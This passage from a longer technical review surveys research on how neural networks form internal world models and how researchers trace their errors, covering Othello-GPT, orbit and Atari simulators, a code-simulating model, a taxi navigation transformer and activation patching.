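The comparison between training sets is more useful for finding the source of the errors. Noisy shortest paths supplied more data of the same kind as plain shortest paths, 1.7 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads) against 120 million, and the model trained on them was far larger, but its compression was no better. Training on random walks, which visit the same places in many different ways, did improve compression.

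Othello shows the same pattern. The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and the one trained on random games scored 0.98. When the team replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, 5% of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the other model. The two training sets also differed greatly in size, so the Othello result alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

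Later researchers have used the scores to evaluate changes in training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a taxi model to predict several moves at once raised compression precision but slightly lowered distinction precision. A method that makes a network treat more routes as ending in the same place can also make it do so for routes that end in different places.

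### What a trained model learns next

All these tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead examine how a model learns a new task. When many rules fit a few examples, every learner tends toward some rules over others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should tend toward rules that depend on the state of that world.

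Their inductive bias probe starts by giving each room in the house a random label, 0 or 1, and training the network further on a few labeled walks. Researchers then have the network label new walks, and they repeat the procedure with many random labelings. A network that generalizes by room gives all walks that end in the kitchen the same label, whatever the route, and often gives different labels to walks that end in different rooms.

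Let $\hat m_D$ be the model after further training on a small dataset $D$, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the state to which the input $x$ leads. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')\big).$$

R-IB measures whether the model gives the same label to inputs in the same state, and D-IB whether it gives different labels to inputs in different states. A model that gives every walk the same label would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of 0. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test doesn't depend on how the researcher describes the state, so it avoids the problem of whether to describe Othello pieces as black and white or as own and opponent's.

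In the best-known result, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, and its predictions reached an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further on small tasks that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. On these tasks, the transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

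They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit numbers found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true state, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

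The first result is strong evidence that a network can predict orbits accurately without learning mechanics in general. The five strange laws are weaker evidence. The program always returns some formula, so unstructured errors could produce a different formula for each sample even if the network contains no laws.

The choice of force also makes the test harder than it looks. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass barely affects its orbit, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on each other. Encoding that mass would therefore hardly have improved the network's predictions, as in Vakalis's case of a variable that hardly lowers the training loss. This can't fully explain the failure, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which the network could compute from the positions in its input. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that the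 reason for the failure remained unclear.

In Othello, the probe revealed more about what the models were missing. Vafa, Chang and colleagues further trained models to output the whole board. The boards they produced were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true board. The D-IB scores showed the same tendency, since the models confused two different boards more often when both allowed the same next moves.

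That result need not contradict the earlier finding that Othello-GPT contains a board and uses it, because a network can use a board to select legal moves without relying on it when it learns a new task. On a few new examples, the transformer trained on Othello did no better at respecting the state than one trained from scratch (0.70 against 0.71), and it was worse at distinguishing states.

### Replacing one part of the output with the right answer

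Some models write out their intermediate steps, so researchers can correct one kind of step and see whether the other steps then come out right. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, did this with CWM, a language model trained to simulate Python programs. CWM writes out each command a program executes, which is the action in this world, and the value of every variable, which make up its state.

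CWM predicted the right result for 85.0% of the programs in CruxEval-O and 91.4% in HumanEval, two standard benchmarks. In one of the two main groups of failures, the model ran out of space, because listing the variables after every step of a long loop takes up a lot of it. This happened in 0.8% of all cases on CruxEval-O and 4.1% on HumanEval.

Most of the other failures involved strings, which are pieces of text. Strings made up 46% of the outputs on CruxEval-O but 73% of the wrong answers. On HumanEval, the figures were 17% and 44%.

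Rahmani then tested whether strings caused the errors or just happened to appear in difficult programs, by nesting simple functions inside each other and changing only the type of data. With five nested functions, CWM was right every time on numbers, lists and five other types, though with just ten examples of each. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for two functions to 25% for five. CWM's average accuracy on the individual string functions was 95.3%. If errors were independent, it would get five in a row right about 79% of the time rather than 25%, so nesting makes each step harder.

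Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, the division of text into tokens. For example, the separator "-." is one token when it stands alone, but that token doesn't occur in the tokenized form of "a-.-.b", so CWM can fail to split the text at the separator. The explanation fits the errors, but Rahmani did not test it directly by training a version of CWM that reads single characters. Rewriting the failed programs to show more intermediate values raised the accuracy for five string functions only from 25% to 28%.

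One experiment tests CWM on programs that only shuffle five variables, between 8 and 128 times. CWM's accuracy falls as the programs get longer, and its written steps show that the errors come from miscopying the program's commands rather than losing track of the variables. In a short example with three variables, the values are 6, 8 and 6, and the program's next command swaps the first two, which should give 8, 6 and 6. CWM instead writes a command that moves the last value to the front, followed by 6, 6 and 8, which are the correct values for the command it wrote.

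To test this, Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, so that CWM had to predict only the variables (a technique called teacher forcing). Accuracy at 128 shuffles was then about 90%, whereas it had collapsed without this help. The errors therefore seem to come mainly from generating commands, not from the transition rule.

The strength of this conclusion depends on whether teacher forcing also restores the correct variables after each command. Rahmani writes that it does in a blog post about the work, *Debugging Code World Models*, but the main text of the paper doesn't mention this. If CWM had to carry its own values through 128 steps, 90% accuracy would imply an error in only about one step in 1,200. If it received the correct values each time, it never had to track the variables for more than one step, and 90% would be much less impressive. The experiment would also have corrected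 both the commands and the variables at once. The written steps still support the diagnosis, since they show a correct update after a wrong command, but they don't show how well CWM would track the variables over a long program.

### Which time steps caused the loss

Rahmani's method identifies a faulty subtask. Li, Lee and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (May 2026), look for faulty time steps. They consider an agent that learned to act inside a world model and then does worse in the real environment. The transfer gap is

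$$\Delta = Y_{\text{env}} - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{wm}}],$$

where $Y_{\text{env}}$ is the agent's total reward (its return) in one recorded real run and $\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{wm}}]$ is its expected return in the world model.

The main example is the video game Pong. The agent scores 21 in the world model. In the "real" game, the screen goes black at 15 of roughly 1,750 time steps and the agent scores 15, so the gap is −6. Most blackouts do no harm because the agent recovers within a few moves. The harmful ones are hard to find by watching, since a blackout at step 536 doesn't make the agent lose a point until around step 600.

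To measure what a set of steps $Z$ contributes, Li, Lee and colleagues replay the run with the world model's behavior at those steps and the real behavior everywhere else. As long as the replay matches the recorded run, they reuse the recorded events, including the outcomes of chance. Let $g(Z)$ be the number of points this regains. (They use the opposite sign.) The credit for step $t$ is its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among players:

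$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \not\ni t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[g(Z\cup\{t\}) - g(Z)\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. In other words, one repairs the steps in every possible order and averages how many points are regained at the moment of repairing step $t$. The values add up to the total number of points regained by repairing everything.

In Pong, two blackouts matter, at steps 536 and 1311. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that repairing only the first regains 3 points, repairing only the second regains 1, and repairing both regains 6. Step 536 contributes 3 points if repaired first and 5 if repaired second, so its average value is 4. Step 1311 contributes 1 point if repaired first and 3 if repaired second, so its average value is 2.

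Averaging over orders also gives credit to redundant errors, which a test of single steps would miss. If either of two errors alone were enough to lose all 6 points, each would have a Shapley value of 3.

The difficulty is the number of sets, which is $2^{1750}$ for the Pong run. The method therefore treats whole blocks of time as single players and works by recursive halving:

- In the first round, it splits the run into two halves of about 875 steps. Each half contains one harmful blackout, so it keeps both.
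- In the second round, it splits them into quarters. Step 536 is in the second quarter and step 1311 just inside the third. Repairing the first or last quarter changes nothing, so it discards both.
- It continues to halve the remaining blocks until they contain a single step. This takes 11 rounds, because $2^{10}$ is less than 1,750 and $2^{11}$ is more.

After each split, at most about four blocks remain. These have only 16 possible combinations, so the whole search needs roughly 160 replays. (An appendix gives slightly different figures for this example, about 1,860 steps and ten blackouts, but the number of rounds is the same.)

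Li, Lee and colleagues compared their method with a non-recursive version that estimates the same values for all steps at once, and with two popular tools, SHAP and LIME. Both tools normally score the inputs to a prediction by varying them, and here they scored time steps. The table shows how much of the gap in Pong disappeared after removing the blackouts that each method ranked highest, averaged over ten attempts:

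| Length of run | Recursive halving | Non-recursive | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 500 | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Recursive halving needed between 28 and 156 replays. The non-recursive version needed about 4,200 replays for a run of 300 steps and failed on longer runs, where the limit was 5,000. Results were similar in CoinRun, a platform game in which the researchers added gusts of wind or turned coins into penalties. In one run of 1,000 steps, ten gusts cut the agent's jumps short, but repairing two of them restored the full score. In a simple grid world with up to five planted penalties, the method found all of them among a million steps.

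The perfect scores in Pong are less impressive than they look, because the test made it hard for the researchers' own method to fail. They took the shortest list of blackouts from the top of that method's ranking whose removal restored the score, then removed the same number for each of the other methods. The list's length is still informative, since it had only one or two entries. The grid world is a fairer test because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, but its penalties don't affect anything that happens later.

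SHAP and LIME were also at a disadvantage because they replayed the game with new random events instead of the recorded ones. The non-recursive version is the better comparison, and it shows that halving greatly reduces computation when few steps matter.

That condition is one of the method's main assumptions. With $K$ harmful steps, the computation grows in proportion to $2^K$, so 30 of them would mean about a billion combinations per round. The method also assumes that the effects of the steps within a block roughly add up and that all harmful steps push the return in the same direction. If one error lowers the return by 3 points and another in the same block raises it by 3, repairing the block leaves the return unchanged, and the method discards both.

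Li, Lee and colleagues argue that systematic errors usually hurt an agent that has optimized its behavior for the world model. For other cases, they suggest a second run that uses the absolute size of the change. This wouldn't help in the example, because the change there is zero.

### From a time step to a component

Li, Lee and colleagues introduced all the errors themselves and tested no trained world models. They used an unmodified game in place of the world model and a copy with added disturbances in place of reality. They leave learned models to future work.

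The method has to return the real environment to an earlier state and continue from there, which is possible in a game emulator but not on a road. A learned model could simulate the replays instead, but *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened can't determine by itself what another action would have led to in the same event. In its example, a boat drifts in a hidden current. An ordinary world model predicts where a different heading would have taken the boat on average over all currents, ignoring what the boat's actual drift reveals about the current it is in. The paper proposes adding that drift to the prediction for the new heading.

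Even if the method worked on a learned simulator of Pong, it would only identify the step at which the ball went to the wrong place. It would not show whether the simulator had misread the ball's position in the earlier frames, applied a wrong rule for the bounce, or predicted the right position and drawn it badly. Rahmani could separate commands from variables because CWM writes both as text, where anyone can correct them. The taxi models write only directions. If they represent a position at all, it is in their activations, and researchers have to intervene there to correct it.

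## Experiments on small models whose world is fully known

For a board game, an Atari game or a street map, a short program can compute the true state at every step. Researchers can compare that state with a network's activations and find where the two diverge, so small models of such worlds offer the best chance of tracing an error to its source.

### Othello and the wrong labels

Because their linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same network with different labels. Linear probes that classified tiles as "black", "white" or "empty" were correct for about 75% of tiles. Linear probes that classified them as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player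 about to move, were correct for 99.6%, better than the nonlinear color probes (98.7%).

A toy case shows why the labels matter. Suppose the network stores one number for each tile, +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's turns, and a white disc does the reverse. Over many turns both colors average about zero, so a linear probe can't use the number to separate them. A nonlinear probe can separate them by combining the number with whose turn it is.

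Someone using the linear color probe to investigate an illegal move would have found a quarter of the tiles wrong and might have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent the board accurately. Later work supports the view that it does. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports 99.5% accuracy with the new labels, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, learn the board layout when trained on Othello.

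Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" made the board much simpler to edit. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' step-by-step adjustment averaged 0.12 errors.

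Linear features also make it easier to trace a computation backward. The residual stream is a sum, so its projection onto any direction splits exactly into one contribution from each component. Nanda and colleagues used this to find where the network computes which tiles are empty. For each move already played, attention heads in the first layer add a vector that points almost opposite to that tile's "empty" direction (the average cosine is −0.86). A probe's accuracy on empty tiles rises from 76.8% before those heads to 98.9% after them.

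Nobody has traced Othello-GPT's remaining illegal moves in this way. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the probability of an illegal move grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The model's internal board may be inaccurate late in the game, since Nanda and colleagues' probes also get worse then. The model may also choose some moves without using the board, since in late positions Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. The model does still use its board at that stage, because edits to it change late moves almost as reliably as early ones.

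Cao and colleagues also built a detector for illegal moves, which measures how much the activations change from one move to the next. It ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. This rises to 75% when they first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations using only a few units from a large dictionary. Researchers could use such a detector to choose which moves to investigate, but Cao and colleagues make no claim about what causes the violations.

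### Probing learned simulators

Zhang applied the same methods to IRIS and DIAMOND, the two simulators of Atari games. The console's memory supplied the true positions in 10,000 frames of each game. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks, linear probes had these $R^2$ scores at the best layer:

| Probe reads from | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
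|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect scores for the paddle and the score counter mean little, because a linear probe can read both from the raw pixels. The ball scores are more informative, although the pixel baseline may understate how well a linear probe can find the ball from pixels. The baseline's $R^2$ is far below zero, so the probe did worse on new frames than a constant guess, which suggests that it overfitted to thousands of pixel values. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, probes found the ball much more accurately in both simulators ($R^2$ of at least 0.95).

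The probe scores at each layer suggest where an error could enter. In IRIS, probes on the part that compresses a frame into codes already reach an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85. If IRIS draws the ball in the wrong place, it makes sense to check the compression first. Zhang's probes use one frame at a time, however, so they could miss motion information that the transformer adds.

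In DIAMOND, the linear probe's score peaks at the narrowest part of the network and falls to −0.27 in a later layer. A small neural network can still decode information about the ball from that later layer with an $R^2$ of 0.91. As with Othello, someone who used only linear probes might wrongly conclude that the layer no longer contained this information.

To test whether IRIS uses these directions, Zhang pushed the activations in one layer along them. Larger pushes changed the predicted codes more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence, because a larger push in almost any direction will change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A change in the codes also doesn't show that the ball moved to the intended position.

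Experiments like these usually require new code for every type of simulator, since the standard tools for reading activations assume a language model. Challagundla and colleagues present WorldModelLens, software that provides a common interface. It stores each activation under a component name and a time step, and it can rerun a recorded sequence with one activation overwritten to show how the edit changes the simulated future.

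One use of the software is activation patching, which means replacing an activation in one run with its value from another. In this case, the value comes from a clean run and goes into a corrupted one. If $m$ is some measure of the output, the share of the damage that the patch undoes is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

WorldModelLens also computes a "surprise" for each step, the difference between the internal state the simulator predicted and the one it encodes after receiving the real frame. A researcher could use surprise to choose a time step and then patch components there, but Challagundla and colleagues haven't yet done this for an actual error. They call the software an alpha version and ran the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions. In that model, the image patches that received the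 most attention often weren't the ones that affected the prediction most, so attention alone is a poor guide to the source of an error.

### A second look at the taxi model

Vafa, Chen and colleagues concluded from their taxi models' routes that the models were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the model trained on random walks, which has 48 layers and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide. They found that it contained a good map and that most of its illegal moves came from poorly tracking the taxi's position.

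They found the intersections by averaging. For an intersection $v$, let $c_v$ be the average activation over many visits to it, and let $\bar c$ be the overall average. The difference-in-means feature is

$$u_v = c_v - \bar c.$$

They decoded the taxi's position in a new ride by choosing the intersection whose average activation was closest to the current one. At layer 18, this method was right 99.7% of the time, slightly more often than a trained linear probe (98.1%). The method decoded 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Averaging leaves almost no room to fit a spurious match, so these features largely avoid the overfitting that makes flexible alignment maps untrustworthy.

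#### The teleportation edit

Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these features. For example, suppose the walker in the four-room house is in the kitchen and the goal is the hall, so the right move is west. From the bedroom, which is also one move from the hall, the right move is south. If a researcher subtracts the kitchen feature from the activations and adds the bedroom feature, and the network then outputs "south", it has chosen a move for the edited position.

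In the taxi model, they moved the encoded position from an intersection $X$ to another intersection $T$ with a single edit at layer 11:

$$h \leftarrow h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X,$$

where $h$ is the activation. In 200 test scenes, the model made the right move for the new position 93.0% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8.0% of the time when they used random intersections' features. In a larger test, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of intersections. This is much stronger evidence than Zhang's, because the edit has to produce a particular move and the comparison with random intersections rules out a general disturbance.

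#### The streets

To test whether the model had learned a map or only a list of intersections, Beckmann and colleagues first applied the model's output layer directly to each intersection's average activation at layer 31, a technique called the logit lens. This gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. But the model could have learned which exits an intersection has without learning where they lead, so the researchers ran two further tests.

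In the street test, they inserted the feature of one intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's feature grew most. They replaced the rest of the prompt's activations with averages so that the result didn't depend on a particular ride. The feature of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. The probes were correct 89.2% of the time on intersections that were not in their training data.

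These scores are consistent with some wrong streets, because the right intersection is missing from the top five for about one street in fifteen. But the street test also seems to miss streets that a model has learned. A smaller taxi model's top-five score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% over the last nine-tenths of training, while the probes became more accurate. Beckmann and colleagues think the averaged prompt becomes too artificial for a model that relies on several past positions.

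#### Position and direction

The model uses its estimates of earlier positions to work out its current one. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from all earlier steps of a ride, the accuracy of the current position at layer 18 fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the last six positions restored it to 91.7%, and keeping the last twenty to 99.2%. A transformer that does this can recover from a brief mistake, because several recent positions contribute to the next estimate.

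The model chooses among legal moves using what the researchers call a goal compass. To find it, they subtracted each intersection's average from the activations and sorted ride states into 16 groups by the direction of the destination. The compass's two axes are $\sum_b m_b\cos\theta_b$ and $\sum_b m_b\sin\theta_b$, where $m_b$ is the average of group $b$ and $\theta_b$ is its direction.

An activation's position between these axes gives an angle that points toward the destination with a median error of 18.1 degrees. Setting this angle to a chosen direction for up to 12 moves made the taxi travel in that direction, also with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

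Removing the compass cut the share of 18-to-32-move trips that reached the goal from 94% to 23%, but about 99.5% of moves were still legal. A model whose taxi ends up in the wrong place may therefore have an accurate map and still be poor at judging direction.

Wandering routes aren't necessarily errors of either kind, since the training rides wander too. Beckmann and colleagues shortened the average successful route from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest path by changing the strength of one other direction in activation space.

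### From a weak signal to an illegal move

The model has 4,516 intersection directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so many of them must overlap. They overlap more than necessary, since 90% of their variance lies in just 244 dimensions. On average, a direction is 48.1 degrees from its nearest neighbor.

Beckmann and colleagues studied how this overlap affects the rides that Vafa, Chen and colleagues had used to reconstruct the model's map. They call these rides the stress test. Half of the destinations are at least 32 moves from the origin, compared with at least 9 in training. The model reached 81% of the destinations, and 8.5% of its rides contained an illegal move.

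The failures were concentrated in states where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal. In these states, the signal for the taxi's true intersection became much weaker. These states made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the stress test, but 57.4% of the illegal moves in the stress test occurred in them.

The median values for one common type of failure show how a weak signal becomes an illegal move:

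1. The signal for the true intersection drops to 244. In their repairs, Beckmann and colleagues restored it to 509.
2. The direction for a wrong intersection has a cosine of 0.38 with the true one. It therefore gets a reading of about 93 from the true signal alone, and needs about 151 more from noise to overtake it. If the true signal were 509, it would need about 316 more.
3. The noise happens to supply enough, so the wrong intersection becomes the most active.
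4. Later layers raise the scores of moves that are legal at the wrong intersection. The two intersections share only about a third of their legal moves, so the model can easily choose one that doesn't exist where the taxi actually is.

Beckmann and colleagues reproduced this chain in rides where the position was correct. When they weakened the position signal and added noise, the model made illegal moves. They also took 400 healthy states from late in rides and added the direction of a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the highest strength, the model's top-ranked move became illegal in 48% of cases, compared with 12% for a random direction. In all of the 48%, the move was legal at the wrong intersection.

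#### Four types of failure

They sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the state of the position features just before the move. The last column of the table shows how much of the probability of illegal moves disappeared when they removed everything from the position features except the signal for the true intersection:

| Type | Share | State of the position features | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
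| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection whose direction overlaps with the true one is most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection is most active, but wrong ones still raise illegal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | A wrong intersection with almost no overlap is most active | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | Noise is high, and a feature that promotes stopping is active | 74% |

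In another 6% of cases, the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.1%, but the random draw picked one. The remaining 0.5% fit none of the types.

The repairs are better evidence than the classification. When the later layers receive a clean signal for the true intersection, they mostly produce legal moves, so the main fault can't be in the transition rules or the output step. If the model had learned an imaginary street at that intersection, the clean signal would have made the model more likely to take that street.

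More than one repair works, as expected from the arithmetic of interference. In fatal slips, removing the wrong intersection eliminated 55% of the illegal probability, and strengthening the true signal eliminated 56%. In full corruption, where the true signal was even weaker (171), strengthening it eliminated 75%, and removing the wrong intersection eliminated 34%.

The exact percentages for the types are less reliable. Beckmann and colleagues call a failure a silent slip if the illegal move would be legal at any of the wrong intersections among the 13 highest readings. A random intersection allows the move 32% of the time, so at least one of 13 unrelated intersections would allow it more than 99% of the time. The rule therefore excludes almost nothing, which partly explains why so few failures are unclassified. Better evidence is that the most active wrong intersection alone allowed the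 move in 55% of silent slips.

A feature can accompany an error without causing it, as happens in give-up slips. These errors occur late in rides that are still far from the goal, when a feature that promotes stopping becomes active. Removing that feature made the model less likely to stop but barely changed the probability of an illegal move. Reducing the unusually large activity elsewhere in the residual stream lowered that probability by 15.2 percentage points more than random edits did.

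Some of the "noise" may also not be random. If it were all random, averaging over 24 visits to an intersection would reduce its size to about 21% of a single visit's. It fell to only 30%, so most of it varies from visit to visit but some is consistent across visits. The weakening of the true signal may be partly learned too. Replacing only the destination with a more distant one weakened the signal in 87% of cases, and Beckmann and colleagues don't know what purpose this serves.

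### Why many slips are harmless

Often the most active intersection is wrong, but no illegal move follows. In these cases, the true signal was moderately weak (360) and the wrong direction was close to the true one, with a cosine of 0.65. In the median case, both intersections had the same legal moves.

This happens because the model tends to give similar directions to intersections with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this tendency affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their sets of legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average of its own group than to that of any other group. Distance on the map mattered less than legal moves to how similar two intersections' directions were.

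In the house, this kind of packing would represent the kitchen and the study with similar directions, and a model that confused them would make no illegal move until the next step. In the taxi model, the record of earlier positions often corrects the mistake in time. Under stress, the most active intersection was wrong at 1.5% of steps, and the model recovered within five moves in 68% of these cases.

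Vafa, Chang and colleagues treated the confusion of states with the same next moves as a weakness in a world model. The taxi model shows that a model can have this tendency and still represent the individual states accurately. During the training of a smaller taxi model, the groups formed early, when the model could predict legal moves but couldn't yet reliably distinguish intersections within a group, so grouping probably didn't begin as protection against errors. It may have been the easiest way to reduce the training loss, and the protection may have helped preserve it later.

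The packing also makes errors harder to find from the model's outputs alone, because the first illegal move may come several steps after the model's representation of the position became wrong.

### Supplying the true position

The same fault explains much of the model's poor performance on the other outside tests. In the hardest detour test, each move has a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Repeated forced moves kept the taxi far from its goal late in the ride, where the position signal is weak. A single forced move weakened the signal no more than one of the model's own moves did.

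For the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. The activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest. For this model, a low compression score therefore mainly reflects errors on long continuations and doesn't show that the two routes led to different internal positions.

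If weak position tracking causes these failures, supplying the true position should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's feature at layer 11 after every move:

| Test | Original model | With the true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful detour rides | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

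The edit removed about two-thirds of the failures in the stress test but only about a quarter of those in the detour test. Some detour failures involve no illegal move. In a larger run of 10,000 detours, 25.6% ended with an illegal move and 10.7% with the taxi stopping in the wrong place. Even so, success would have risen to almost 90% if the edit had prevented every illegal move and those rides had then reached their goals.

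The most likely reason for the smaller gain is that the edit adds the right position without removing the wrong ones. Full corruption accounted for about half of the illegal moves in the detour test, compared with 29% in the stress test, and the added signal may be too weak in fully corrupted states. A stronger edit, or one that also cleared the noise, might help more, but this result supports only the claim that position tracking is one important source of the detour failures.

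### How far the result reaches

Both the diagnosis and the repair depend on an outside program that contains the true map. Without it, nobody could compute the average activation for each intersection, recognize that the most active one is wrong, or add the right one. Anyone who has such a program could use it to track the taxi and would have little need for the model's estimate. The repair is therefore a good test of the diagnosis but not a practical way to fix a model of an unknown world.

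The world is also unusually convenient to study. It has a few thousand states, and each move has exactly one result. The model visits the same intersections repeatedly, which makes averaging possible. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what else a model would need in a more complex world. A language model may never encounter the same situation twice, and no one has a list of all the situations it might represent.

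The good map also belongs to the model trained on random walks. The two trained on shortest paths look much worse on nearly every measure:

| Measure | Random walks | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 99.6% | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 99.4% | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| Next intersection read correctly by probes | 89.2% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
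| Median error when steering by the compass | 18.1° | 25.8° | 23.2° |
| Stress rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 71.7% | 74.7% |

Fairly good evidence supports the conclusion that these models lack an accurate street map. They do have a usable sense of direction, so they seem to have learned which way to go without learning much about where they are.

However, the 12.7% figure understates how much the shortest-path model represents. In a separate experiment on that model, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the difference-in-means features. Most of the information about position is therefore present, but averaging extracts it poorly. Yet the teleportation edit succeeded 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with difference-in-means. The model may contain information about its position that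 it hardly uses, or neither method may have found the directions that it does use. The second problem is much the same as the one that made Othello-GPT's representation of the board seem nonlinear at first.

Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of models also suggests that training affects how reliably a model uses a good map. A much narrower model trained on the same random walks had a map of similar quality but made only about a third as many position errors per step under stress. The extra training may explain the difference, since the narrower model went through the data six times and the wider one only once. Training on long rides with distant goals might also strengthen the position signal, but they haven't retrained a model to test this.

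Even though they had the true map, they traced most illegal moves only to the position signal and the conditions that weaken it. They didn't identify which attention heads or other components write the signal too weakly.

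## Tracing errors to components inside language models

Nobody has the equivalent of the taxi model's street map for a general language model, so researchers usually begin with the model's components. They change or score one component at a time and measure the effect on the answer. The simplest methods need only the model and two prompts, while the most demanding ones require training a second network with millions of features.

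### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain activation patching with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher who wants to know where the model handles the landmark could take these steps:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in". The Colosseum prompt is the clean one, and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one.
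2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation with its saved value.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Paris" toward "Rome".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component of interest.

Suppose the model's score for "Rome" is 4 above its score for "Paris" on the clean prompt and 4 below it on the corrupted prompt. If a patch raises the difference from −4 to 2, it has recovered 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. This percentage means little when the two prompts produce nearly the same output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how language models count letters in words, therefore uses only pairs of prompts whose scores differ by more than 0.5.

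To trace an error, a researcher treats the failing prompt as the corrupted one and uses a similar prompt that the model answers correctly as the clean one. The choice of clean prompt matters because patching only detects components that behave differently on the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the two people but misses components that make the answer a country. Similarly, if the last layer of the house network causes an error by lowering the score of "west" by the same amount on every walk, patching in that layer's contribution from another walk changes nothing.

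Researchers can patch activations in either direction. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean ones were necessary. If the right answer requires two components to work, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough on its own, denoising one restores the answer, but noising one doesn't break it.

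In the house network with two faulty attention heads, correcting either head alone left the wrong room's feature stronger, so a researcher needs noising to find both heads. This means taking a similar walk on which both heads work and copying in the faulty output of one head. The hall feature then rises from 0 to 3 and overtakes the kitchen feature, which is at 2. Two such tests, one for each head, identify the two heads without a search through combinations.

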